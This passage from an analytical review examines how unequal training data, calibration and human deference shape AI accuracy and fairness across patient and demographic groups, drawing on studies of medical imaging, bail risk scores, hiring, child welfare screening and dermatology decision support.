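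This can justify collecting extra data from a small group even if the developer cares only about overall accuracy. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) derives the best way to divide a training set of fixed size among groups. If the groups' curves are the same, each group's share of the data should be proportional to its share of the population raised to the power 1/(1 + β). With β = 0.5, a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply about 19% of the examples.

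Groups can also differ in c, the error that remains however much data is added. If c were 6% in group B, its error at 400 examples would be 11%, the same as group A's at 10,000. Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, though they made up only 3.4% of the sample and white patients made up 71%. Differences in death rates do not explain this well, since Hispanic and Black patients died at similar rates (10.3% and 10.9%) but had very different errors. Chance makes extreme results more likely in small groups, but a test across all five ethnic groups rejected the hypothesis that their errors were equal.

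### When more data from a group do not help

Some groups have harder cases. If a disease produces fainter signs in older patients, training on more scans of older patients will reduce the model's variance, but much of its error will remain.

Labels may also be less accurate where data are sparse. Suppose doctors have missed a fifth of heart attacks in women and recorded those patients as healthy. A model that reproduces the records perfectly will miss the same fifth. Training on more such records would make the model repeat the mistake more consistently, and an evaluator who tested the model against them would not notice it.

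In other cases a group gains little from its own data because the model can borrow from everyone else's. When Chen and colleagues trained separate models for each group, errors rose in both groups, since neither model could learn from the other group's cases. Rolf and colleagues therefore add a term to the learning curve:

error in group g = k·n_g^(−p) + m·n^(−q) + c

Here n_g is the number of examples from the group and n is the number from all groups. If group membership is irrelevant to the prediction, k is zero and only the total matters. For photographs of skin lesions, the fitted curves suggested that images of people aged 55 and over improved the model's predictions for younger people, but images of younger people did little to improve its predictions for the older group.

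Such curves are too unstable to show precisely how much data to collect from each group. In a simulation with book reviews, Rolf and colleagues used a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews from each of two genres to decide how to divide a new collection of 40,000 between them. Across ten different pilot samples, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

The effect of a group's share of the data also varies widely. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) took models trained on random samples and fine-tuned them (trained them further) on new data. They kept the amount of new data constant and varied one group's share from 0% to 100%. On chest X-rays, the model was equally accurate for older patients whether they made up none or all of the new data. On skin lesions, the model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when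 the new data contained none from that source.

The difference depended largely on how similarly the model represented the groups. A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers before classifying it, and Alloula and colleagues measured how much these lists differed between patients from different groups who had the same diagnosis. If two groups' lists overlapped, an example from one group was about as useful for the other as one of its own, but groups whose lists were far apart needed their own examples. Density in this sense depends on the features the model uses, and a demographic label may be a poor guide to it. In two large radiology models, balancing the data by gender or race had little effect, while balancing by the X-ray's angle or procedure raised average subgroup accuracy by 2 to 3 points.

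These results do not show that developers can leave a group out altogether, because the original training samples included members of every group. When the researchers retrained whole networks instead of only the last layer, the effects were up to ten times as large. A flat curve also does not show that a group is well served, because its error may be high whatever its share of the data.

### Why the user may get no warning

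A person could compensate for sparse data if the model became less confident where it had few training examples, but an ordinary classifier doesn't necessarily become less confident there. Its confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer, which it calculates from the features of the case without counting how many training examples were similar.

Consider a model of disease risk trained only on patients aged 40 to 60:

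probability of disease = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.1 × (age − 50)))

The formula gives a risk of 50% at age 50, 73% at age 60 and 98% at age 90, although the training data contain nobody near 90. If the true risk levels off at 73%, a doctor will see a nearly certain diagnosis that is wrong for more than a quarter of patients that age. A system that hands only low-confidence cases to a person would not hand over these cases.

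Checking a model's confidence over the whole population can miss overconfidence in a small group. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence in 1,000 cases and gets 900 of them right. Its confidence looks perfectly calibrated because it matches the share of right answers. But if the model is right in 874 of 950 cases from group A and 26 of 50 from group B, its accuracy is 92% for group A and 52% for group B. A person who trusts the 90% figure equally in both groups will accept wrong advice at a much higher rate for group B.

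Developers can get some warning by training several models on different random samples of the data and checking where their predictions disagree. Disagreement reveals variance but not errors that all the models share. Models with the formula above could all be wrong about a 90-year-old even when their predictions closely agree.

### What reviews of medical imaging have found

Reviews of medical AI published in 2025 and 2026 report substantial gaps in accuracy between groups, but they are weaker evidence about the causes. Their figures cover the accuracy of the AI alone, and clinicians who use it may correct its errors or repeat them.

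*Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (Tjiu and Lu, 2025) reviewed 18 studies with more than 70,000 test images. It used six of them to compare performance by skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest). The pooled AUROC was 0.89 for types I to III and 0.82 for types IV to VI. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen diseased case higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, and guessing would give 0.5. The models therefore ranked about 11 in 100 such pairs wrongly for lighter skin and 18 in 100 for darker skin.

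The direction of this gap is more convincing than its exact size. The review allowed skin tone to be inferred from descriptions or geography where studies did not record it, and it places Taiwan's population at types III to IV, which fall on both sides of its dividing line. It also includes one study in the skin-tone comparison that it elsewhere lists as reporting only accuracy, and its text and tables are inconsistent about whether the main AUROC estimate pools seven studies or 13. Differences in how and where the images were taken could also contribute to the gap. AUROC was 0.90 in specialist clinics, 0.85 in community care and 0.81 for smartphone images, a spread as large as the one between skin tones. Tjiu and Lu analysed skin tone and setting separately, so if one group was photographed more often with phones, the effect of setting could be mistaken for an effect of skin tone.

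*Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (Alluhaibi, 2026) reports results from Kurian and colleagues on two public collections of chest X-rays. They compared the true positive rate, the share of patients with a condition whom the model correctly flags.

| Gap in true positive rate between groups | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 6.2 points | 7.2 points |
| Age | 27.2 points | 24.5 points |
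| Race | 22.6 points | 28.1 points |

A gap of 28.1 points means the model missed about 28 more patients per 100 with a condition in one racial group than in another. Sparse data may not be the main reason for the age gap. On MIMIC-CXR, Alloula and colleagues found that the share of older patients in the fine-tuning data made no difference, although they studied only one diagnosis.

Alluhaibi also describes an experiment by Jackson, Yan and Malin, who repeated some training examples more often to offset differences in how common the disease was. This cut a racial gap in false negatives from roughly 8.4 points to 2.1, with no material change in AUROC. Repeating examples adds no new patients, so it may have shifted the scores relative to the cut-off for a positive diagnosis without making the model better at telling sick patients from healthy ones. Part of a gap in missed diagnoses can therefore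 come from where the developers set the cut-off, even when the model ranks patients equally well in both groups.

The review covers 87 publications, but a single author screened the abstracts and extracted the data. Alluhaibi did not pool the results because the studies measured different things. The skin-tone figures come from Tjiu and Lu, so they are not independent confirmation. Only 44% of the publications reported the uncertainty of their subgroup results. Unrepresentative data were the most common explanation for bias, making up 38% of the mechanisms the publications described, while faulty labels made up 19%. These percentages measure how often researchers mention a cause, not how much error it produces.

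Gaps do not appear everywhere, or always in the same direction. Ojukwu, Mamah and colleagues (2026), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*, reviewed 27 publications on the United States and found that the size and direction of racial differences varied with the model, the type of image and the population. They cite an evaluation of AI support for breast ultrasound by Koo and colleagues (2023) among the evidence for differences between groups, although it is titled as a validation of "racial and ethnic non-bias". The review cannot show how often AI performs equally well across racial groups, because it gives no pooled estimate and many of the publications do not measure AI accuracy by race. One of these concerns waiting times for children in emergency departments, although the review's stated criteria exclude studies of children alone.

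### How rare outcomes affect deference

Class imbalance can change how people use advice as well as how often the model errs. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), von Felten, Schöning and colleagues asked 46 laypeople to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Participants judged 60 cases with each of two models, giving a first answer before they saw the model's diagnosis and could change their minds. One model was trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease. The other was trained on 95,979 cases of dengue and only 10,862 of colds and influenza combined, as if in a dengue outbreak. The instructions correctly described dengue as very rare in Europe, so the diseases that were sparse in this model's training data are the ones that are common in reality.

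The balanced model was correct in 81.9% of test cases and the unbalanced model in 73.2%. But for the experiment, the researchers chose 30 correct and 30 incorrect predictions from each, so participants saw equally accurate advice from both.

| | Balanced model | Unbalanced model |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR (wrong first answers corrected after right advice) | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| RSR (right first answers kept after wrong advice) | 0.58 | 0.75 |

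With the unbalanced model, participants gave up 25% of their right answers after wrong advice but corrected only 12% of their wrong answers after right advice. At those rates, advice improves accuracy only if cases where only the AI is right are more than twice as common as cases where only the human is right. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the model's systematic errors and stopped relying on it. Another possibility is that participants believed the instructions, which said that dengue was very rare. That gave them good reason to reject a dengue diagnosis even when it was right, and dengue was heavily over-represented among these cases.

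The experiment also looked for base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how common something is. Before seeing advice, participants correctly chose dengue less often than a cold, but they chose influenza about as often as a cold. Advice from the unbalanced model then pushed them toward dengue. Compared with the effect of the balanced model's advice, it doubled the odds that they would choose dengue over a cold (odds ratio 2.00). Over the trials, even their first answers shifted toward dengue with the unbalanced model and away from it with the balanced one.

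This shift complicates measures such as RAIR and RSR, because after dozens of cases with a model, a person's first answer may already reflect the model's earlier advice. The evidence for the shift is tentative, since the researchers added the analysis of change over time after registering their plan, and the symptoms came from synthetic data.

The experiment compared diseases and did not divide patients into demographic groups. Rare outcomes are not the same as small groups, because a disease can be rare in a large group, as breast cancer is in men, or common in a small one. The results therefore do not show that people follow AI differently when they judge members of a minority.

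## Do judges, recruiters and officials follow AI differently depending on who is being judged?

A human-AI team can disadvantage a group in two ways that look alike in the final decisions. One is unequal following, where the decision-maker accepts the same AI advice more readily for one person than for another. The other is equal following of a biased AI, where the decision-maker gives the advice the same weight for everyone but the advice favours one group.

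Bias in the AI and bias in how recruiters use its advice need different remedies. Training recruiters to treat men and women alike would not correct a biased AI, and a better model would not stop a recruiter from ignoring good advice about women.

### Risk scores in court

In the best-known experiment on whether people follow AI differently depending on who is being judged, Green and Chen (2019, *Disparate Interactions*) recruited 554 laypeople online. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real American defendants and estimated each defendant's chance of missing court or being arrested again if released before trial. The profiles gave the defendant's age, type of offence, criminal history, race and gender. A randomly chosen group of participants also saw a risk score from a model that did not use race or gender. All the defendants had been released, so the researchers knew whether each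 one had missed court or been arrested again.

Green and Chen collected estimates for the same 500 defendants from one group of participants who saw the score and another who did not. They measured the score's influence much like a weight of advice, but used the two groups' average estimates instead of one person's first and final answers. A score above the unaided estimate, which indicated greater risk, had more influence when the defendant was Black (0.68) than when the defendant was white (0.54; 95% confidence interval for the difference 0.02 to 0.25). A score below the unaided estimate had about the same influence, roughly 0.6, for Black and white defendants.

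The racial difference in the score's influence was small. When the score was higher than the unaided estimate, seeing it raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white ones, and chance could explain that difference (p = 0.076). Green and Chen obtained a much smaller p-value (0.003) by counting every prediction separately, but the predictions were not independent because each participant made 25. The difference in influence appeared only when the score exceeded the unaided estimate by about 10 points.

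Participants in Green and Chen's study went above the score in 30.0% of predictions about Black defendants and 22.0% of those about white defendants, and below it in 29.2% and 37.2%, respectively. Race was not significantly related to these departures once the analysis included criminal record and the other details in the profile. Participants seem to have counted prior arrests and convictions twice, raising their estimates for a record that the score already reflected. Black defendants in the sample had longer records on average, so this mistake affected them more.

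Even so, the score made estimates more accurate for both groups. If an estimate above 50% counts as a prediction of misconduct, the false positive rate was 17.7% without the score, 14.8% with it and 10.1% for the score alone. For each race, seeing the score closed about 39% of the gap between participants' false positive rate and the score's own. But with the score, participants still had a false positive rate of 18.3% for Black defendants and 9.0% for white defendants. An evaluator would need to measure both the improvement and the final error rates to see that the benefit was equal but a large disparity remained.

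Participants did not set bail or bear responsibility for the result, so judges may behave differently. The most detailed evidence about judges comes from Kentucky, where courts use a points system to sort defendants by risk. From 2011 to 2013, 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high, according to the Minneapolis Fed. Judges could already see these levels when a new law in June 2011 began recommending release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk.

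*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used the change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. Risk was still calculated the same way, and high-risk cases, which received no new recommendation, served as the comparison. Among low- and moderate-risk cases, the share of decisions without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31%. Part of this rise came from judges who had previously ignored the risk levels and now had to consider them. After adjusting for that, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cut-off for high risk.

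In slides on the same research, Albright reports that the judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk. The Intercept (2020) reports that when the score was moderate, Kentucky judges were more likely to override it and set cash bail if the defendant was Black. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson told the outlet that judges read "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as a warning for Black ones. Both accounts concern the same Kentucky reform, so they are not independent confirmations.

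Other figures from Kentucky suggest that the reform had a much smaller effect. According to American Constitution Society (2018), full compliance would have raised the release rate among low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points, but the rate rose only from 63% to 67%. The figures differ partly because release and lenient bail are different outcomes, since many defendants given money bail pay it and go home. Green and Chen cite an earlier evaluation by Stevenson, which found that the rise in release without money bail faded over time and that the risk assessments had no effect on racial disparities. The lack of effect on disparities is compatible with a racial difference in overrides, as explained below.

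Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied the introduction of risk scores in felony sentencing in Virginia. Defendants with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores shorter ones, but they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges systematically showed leniency to young defendants, whose scores were high because youth predicts reoffending. Albright cites this work as evidence that decision-makers may respond to algorithms differently depending on the age of the person they are judging.

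### Child welfare calls

Following AI differently for different groups can also reduce a disparity. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect decide whether to "screen in" each call (open an investigation). They see a risk score for each call, which a model calculates from public records.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies a period when a technical fault caused the county's risk-scoring tool to display some wrong scores. Workers had changed their decisions when the county introduced the tool, so they were paying attention to it. But they were less likely to follow a score that misstated the risk, even where overriding the recommendation required a supervisor's approval. This is evidence about only one kind of error, because a worker who recognises a score that clashes with the family's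 records may still miss a bias that shifts every score in the same direction.

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, analysed four years of decisions in the same county and interviewed workers. Following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity in screen-in rates between Black and white children, which the workers' decisions reduced to 9%. The workers they interviewed said they considered the whole situation and adjusted for what the algorithm could not take into account.

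This compares AI-assisted workers with the AI alone, not with the same workers deciding without a score, so the tool may still have widened the disparity relative to unaided decisions. A smaller disparity also does not necessarily mean better decisions, because whether the workers protected more children depends on which calls they screened out and whether those families needed help.

### Hiring and lending

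The clearest evidence that people follow a biased AI equally, whichever group is being judged, comes from a résumé-screening experiment. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues recruited 528 people online who were not professional recruiters. For each job, participants had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates. Two were white, two were from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant), and the fifth was clearly unqualified. The four qualified candidates had résumés of similar quality. Names and memberships in student and cultural groups indicated each candidate's race.

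Participants who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose either two white candidates and one who was not white, or one white candidate and two who were not. They chose first without advice, then with recommendations from simulated AI systems that favoured one group to different degrees. The moderate biases either matched those of real language models or reversed them.

| AI's recommendations | Chose mostly white candidates, high-status jobs | Chose mostly white candidates, low-status jobs |
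|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 41.4% |
| Equal | 48.8% | 53.7% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 75.0% | 70.4% |
| Always favoured white candidates | 90.4% | 84.8% |
| Moderately favoured other candidates | 25.0% | 22.7% |
| Always favoured other candidates | 9.3% | 13.8% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from its recommendations. When it was extremely biased, they followed it slightly less, but for high-status jobs they still agreed with it about 90% of the time, whichever group it favoured. The bias in the outcome therefore came almost entirely from the AI's advice.

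The design made it easy to follow the AI. Participants had to prefer one group in every decision, and because the candidates were equally qualified, the résumés gave them little reason to reject the AI's choice. Their pay did not depend on whom they chose. Wilson and colleagues also discarded hundreds of trials, some because participants had picked the unqualified candidate and others because of an error in the recommendations. The results show that people may follow an AI when candidates are equally qualified, but they are weaker evidence of how an experienced recruiter would respond to a strong candidate ranked below a weak one.

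Professionals followed AI much less in an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. The applicants were also real people, drawn from 528 who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they decided how much borrowed money to return. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

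The professionals were randomly assigned to decide alone, with a "generic" AI or with a "fair" one. The generic AI used the applicant's gender and nationality, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The fair AI used neither. Participants knew which kind they had, and those with the generic AI were warned that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants gave the two systems' grades equal weight, but little weight overall. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Even so, participants favoured women without AI, showed no such preference with the fair AI, and favoured men with the generic AI. An AI that most people mostly ignore can have this effect if it pushes in the same direction in every case while people's own reasons for choosing vary. The fair AI did not remove the bias by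 nationality, and the generic AI led participants to discriminate against Italians.

Most participants would have earned more by following either AI in every case than they did by making their own choices. Telling people to override the AI more freely would therefore have reduced their earnings, because the discriminatory AI also gave useful information about performance.

In a field study, recruiters made the outcome more equal. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, over 27 months. For each vacancy, an AI listed 100 candidates from a database of CVs. A recruiter could check the list before searching the database, or skip it and search alone. They measured gender balance with a parity ratio:

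parity ratio = share of available women selected ÷ share of available men selected

A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and a lower number means that women are under-represented.

| Candidates selected | Parity ratio |
|---|---|
| By the AI alone (top of its list) | 0.699 |
| By recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| By recruiters who checked the list, in total | 0.854 |
| of which from the AI's list | 0.791 |
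| of which from their own later searches | 0.876 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that humans and AI together produced the fairest lists. But recruiters chose when to check the AI's list, often based on the industry and how hard the vacancy seemed. The parity ratio compares women and men across the whole database, not only among those qualified for the vacancy, so it also depends on the kind of job. If recruiters checked the list more often for jobs that suit many of the women in the database, the ratio would be higher for those vacancies even if the AI had no influence.

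The AI's own lists suggest that something like this happened. Its top candidates had a ratio of 0.710 for the vacancies where recruiters checked the list and 0.699 for all vacancies, which implies about 0.68 where they skipped it, given the number of vacancies in each group. The AI made its list before the recruiter chose whether to look, so the difference of about 0.03 between checked and skipped vacancies must come from the vacancies themselves. Among the candidates recruiters contacted, the ratio differed by only 0.04 between the two groups. (The paper reports this difference as 0.063, which does not match its own averages.) Most of the apparent benefit of combining human and AI could therefore reflect which vacancies recruiters chose to check the list for.

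A comparison within the same vacancies is more convincing. The parity ratio was 0.650 among candidates whom recruiters viewed on the AI's list and 0.791 among those they contacted from it. Dividing the second figure by the first shows that, once a recruiter had seen their entries, women on the list were roughly a fifth more likely than men to be contacted. Recruiters therefore followed the AI unequally, favouring the group that it under-selected. Jobindex hides names, photographs and gender from recruiters, so they may have been responding to something in the CVs that the AI undervalued. The data cover contacts, not hires, and Kaya and Bogers inferred many candidates' gender from first names, although the trends were the same among people who had stated their gender.

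### Why people might follow unequally

In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, participants followed an AI that favoured white candidates for high-status jobs about as much as one that favoured non-white candidates, although people may accept advice more readily when it agrees with what they already believe, including stereotypes. Neither participants' stated beliefs about race and status nor their scores on an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link two ideas, helped predict their choices. An exploratory analysis found one exception, among participants who called the advice unimportant. They hardly followed the AI when its extreme bias matched common stereotypes but did follow it when its extreme bias contradicted them, perhaps because they recognised the familiar bias more easily.

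The European experiment gives this explanation little support either. Participants' preferences about gender and nationality affected their choices equally with and without AI. Gaudeul and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched theirs, but those people may have agreed with the AI rather than deferred to it. Green and Chen's results only partly fit the explanation. If participants believed that Black defendants are dangerous, they should also have resisted scores that lowered their estimates, and they did not.

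Private information about the case is a more defensible reason to override the model. It cannot explain Green and Chen's results, because the only things participants knew about a defendant that the model lacked were race and gender. A hotline worker who has just spoken to a caller does have information the model lacks, and workers in Allegheny County appear to have used such information well, but bail judges appear to use it badly. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. An official who attributes a pattern of overrides to private information therefore needs evidence from that setting.

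Two people can also agree about the risk and still decide differently because they weigh the errors differently. If a false positive is ℓ times as bad as a false negative, a judge who wants to minimise the expected harm should intervene only when

probability of misconduct > ℓ ÷ (1 + ℓ)

Suppose a tool recommends jail for everyone with a risk above 50%, and a judge thinks that unnecessary jail is three times as bad as a missed offence when the defendant is 19 (ℓ = 3), but only equally bad when the defendant is 40 (ℓ = 1). The judge's threshold for jail is then 75% for the 19-year-old and 50% for the 40-year-old. If both have a 60% risk, the judge will follow the recommendation for the 40-year-old and override it for the 19-year-old. This may be what happened in Virginia, where courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making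 Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) warn that a risk score may have the opposite effect, leading people to concentrate on risk and neglect the other aims of a decision.

Following or rejecting AI can have consequences for the decision-maker. Albright argues that a lenient recommendation protects a judge from blame if a released defendant commits a crime. Recommendations changed judges' decisions even though they were based on risk levels the judges already had, and so added no new prediction. Following AI can also have personal drawbacks. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 online workers to categorise images and told some of them that the person assessing them for further work would see how often they switched to the AI's answer. These workers switched in 26.2% of cases and were 76.4% accurate, compared with 30.5% and 79.1% for workers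 whose reliance was private.

Judges may expect harsher criticism if they release a Black defendant who reoffends than if they release a white one who does. If so, a recommendation to release might protect them less from that criticism when the defendant is Black. They could then override it more often for Black defendants without believing them to be more dangerous, and the defendants would still be treated unequally because of race. None of these studies varied the consequences of an error by group, so none tests this possibility directly.

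### Why an override gap alone does not prove prejudice

An override gap is a difference between groups in how often people reject the AI's recommendation. It is simple to calculate from court or company records but easy to misread. In this invented example, a court begins recommending release without money bail for all moderate-risk defendants.

| Moderate-risk defendants (invented example) | White | Black |
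|---|---|---|
| Released without money bail before the recommendation | 35% | 25% |
| Released without money bail after it | 50% | 40% |
| Override rate | 50% | 60% |

Judges in Kentucky override the recommendation more often for Black defendants, but the recommendation raised release without money bail by 15 points in both racial groups. The 10-point gap between the groups existed before the recommendation, and the new policy only made it visible as a difference in overrides. That difference could therefore exist without the reform having widened the disparity in outcomes. The gap may well reflect prejudice in the judges' original decisions, but it does not show that they used the advice unequally.

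Override rates can also differ by race when no judge treats the two groups differently. Suppose one judge overrides 20% of recommendations and hears 80 white and 20 Black defendants, while another overrides 60% and hears 20 white and 80 Black defendants. Together they override 28% of recommendations for white defendants and 52% for Black defendants. This disparity affects defendants, but telling each judge to treat both groups alike would not reduce it, because each already does. Kentucky judges did vary widely in how closely they followed the tool, according to the American Constitution Society's brief.

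Broad risk categories can mislead in the same way. In Kentucky, defendants with 6 points and defendants with 13 both counted as moderate risk. If Black defendants labelled moderate had higher scores on average, judges who noticed their longer records would override more often for them. Comparing defendants with the same exact score, as Albright does, removes this problem, but those defendants still differ in ways the score does not measure, such as the details of the alleged offence.

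An evaluator can therefore learn more by comparing cases with the same score before the same judge, and by checking how decisions changed when the judge saw the recommendation. A randomised experiment like the one in Dane County makes the second comparison much less confounded. The evaluator also needs to know whether the judge's overrides were right, which is hard to establish in court because of selective labels.

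Equal deference across groups is also little evidence of fairness. Wilson and colleagues' participants followed the AI about equally whichever race it favoured, and their decisions were discriminatory as a result. If a score overstates the risk for one group, judges should override it more often for that group, and equal override rates would suggest that nobody was correcting the error.

### What EU law asks of the person in charge

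The European Union's AI Act relies partly on human oversight to prevent such discrimination. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for recruitment and for assessing whether people can repay a loan. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, reject or reverse that output, and intervene in the system's operation or stop it. The article also specifically requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

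Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these requirements would apply to recruitment and credit from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so the date for employers and lenders also depends on the amending legislation.

Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could reject any recommendation and knew that the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, but they gave its grades as much weight as the fair AI's. In follow-up interviews, professionals put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends such guidance and continuous monitoring of the decisions people make with AI. An employer who monitored only the AI's recommendations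 would have missed the nationality bias that remained in participants' decisions when they used the fair AI.

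## Does AI help clinicians equally across patient groups?

Researchers can show clinicians old cases with an established diagnosis and count the right answers for each group of patients, with and without AI, but few have done this. The most detailed evidence comes from skin disease, which can look different on light and dark skin. The rash of Lyme disease, for example, is typically a red or pink bull's-eye on light skin but may look brown, black or purple on dark skin.

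### Skin disease on light and dark skin

*Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 389 dermatologists, 459 primary-care physicians and smaller numbers of trainees and other doctors from 39 countries. The physicians diagnosed skin diseases from photographs alone. The photographs came from a set of 364 covering 46 diseases, and about a third showed dark skin (Fitzpatrick types V and VI). Physicians typed up to three diagnoses in order of likelihood. If the AI suggested a diagnosis they had not listed, they saw it and could ignore it, add it to the list or make it their leading diagnosis. They learned the right answer after every case. The main analysis uses the first ten cases from each of 296 dermatologists and 350 primary-care physicians.

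The researchers trained the AI on 31,219 varied images so that it would be about equally accurate across skin tones. On the eight diseases that made up 78% of the photographs, it was right in 56% of cases on light skin and 58% on dark skin. With this AI's help, dermatologists' leading diagnoses went from 27% to 36% correct, and primary-care physicians' went from 13% to 22%.

Groh and colleagues also report the accuracy gap between skin tones and how the AI changed it. Combining these figures with the share of dark-skin photographs gives approximate accuracies for each patient group.

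| Leading diagnosis right (approximate) | Light skin | Dark skin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists alone | 29% | 24% | 5 points |
| Dermatologists with AI | 38% | 32% | 6 points |
| Primary-care physicians alone | 14% | 11% | 3 points |
| Primary-care physicians with AI | 25% | 17% | 8 points |

These accuracies could be off by a point or two, because the averages cover the eight main diseases while the gaps without AI cover all 46. Still, the AI helped both professions with both groups of patients. Primary-care physicians gained about 11 points on light skin but only about 6 on dark skin, so the gap in their accuracy between the two groups widened by about 5 points (p = 0.008).

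The evidence that the two professions differed in this respect is weaker. For the leading diagnosis, the AI widened the gap by about 4 points more among primary-care physicians than among dermatologists, and chance could explain that difference (p = 0.227). The difference was 8 points (p = 0.034) when a correct diagnosis anywhere on the physician's list counted. The tests also do not account for many physicians seeing the same photograph, and only about 116 of the photographs showed dark skin.

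### Why an equally accurate AI helped unequally

The AI's accuracy cannot explain the wider gap, since it was about the same on both skin tones. The overlap between the AI's correct answers and the physicians' can explain only a little of it. Primary-care physicians working alone were right so rarely that the AI must have been right where they were wrong in 42% to 56% of light-skin cases and 47% to 58% of dark-skin cases. They gained roughly half as much from the AI on dark skin as on light skin, even though it could have corrected them in about as large a share of cases.

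When the AI was wrong, the accuracy of the leading diagnosis fell by only 1.2 points in both professions, which was not statistically significant. The gap therefore most likely widened because primary-care physicians accepted correct suggestions less often for patients with dark skin (a lower *a* in the earlier formula).

Groh and colleagues suggest that the AI prompts physicians to consider diseases they had not thought of, and that generalists know less about which ones they can rule out on dark skin. In *Doctors have more difficulty diagnosing disease when looking at images*, Trafton quotes Groh as saying that generalists "don't know if they should rule a disease out or not". Before seeing any advice, primary-care physicians whose patients were mostly or all white were 7 points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin, counting all three of their diagnoses. This gap fits the explanation,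 which remains a hypothesis because the experiment did not vary what physicians knew.

Under-reliance seems to have reduced accuracy more than over-reliance did. The published averages imply that when the AI's suggestion was right and a primary-care physician's leading diagnosis was wrong, the physician switched to the suggestion only about a fifth of the time. Primary-care physicians were much more willing to add a suggestion to their list of diagnoses, and the share of lists containing the right diagnosis rose from 17% to 47%. Screen design also mattered. When the button for changing the leading diagnosis came last instead of first, the accuracy of the leading diagnosis with AI was 12 points lower among dermatologists and 7 points lower among primary-care physicians, which is about as large as the AI's average benefit.

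### Did the teams also beat the AI?

The gap between patient groups can widen even when clinicians and AI achieve complementarity. If the AI alone had been right in 15% of cases for each skin tone, primary-care physicians with AI would have outperformed both the AI and the unaided physicians in both groups, and the gap would still have widened.

Dermatologists and primary-care physicians working with AI were both less accurate than the AI alone, on light and dark skin. Dermatologists with AI were about 18 points less accurate on light skin and 26 points less accurate on dark skin. For primary-care physicians with AI, the gaps were about 31 points on light skin and 41 points on dark skin.

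But this comparison favours the AI. It chose among nine labels, the eight main diseases and "other", while physicians could name any disease and did not know which ones would appear. Guessing at random, the AI would be right one time in nine and a physician almost never. Groh and colleagues decline to compare the two directly for this reason. The experiment shows that the AI improved on the physician alone for both groups, but it doesn't show whether either team achieved complementarity. To test that, the AI and the physicians would have to choose from the same list.

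Some participants saw suggestions from a version of the AI in which the researchers had corrected 65% of the wrong answers. Primary-care physicians were 4 points more accurate than unaided dermatologists with this version, and 5 points less accurate with the ordinary one. A better AI can make up for a lack of specialist training on average, but this comparison does not show whether it would close the gap between patient groups.

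### How few studies report results by patient group

*Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones* (Ding, Chin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 16 studies of how accurately physicians and medical students diagnose disease on different skin tones, selected from 3,724 articles found in a June 2026 search of two medical databases. Accuracy was lower on skin of colour in 11 studies, higher in three and no different in two. Only one of the 16, the experiment by Groh and colleagues, tested AI support and so provides evidence on whether AI narrows or widens the gap.

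The gap Groh and colleagues found without AI assistance is therefore in the usual direction, though Ding and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low. All 16 studies took place in North America or Europe, and only three used misdiagnosis rates from real care.

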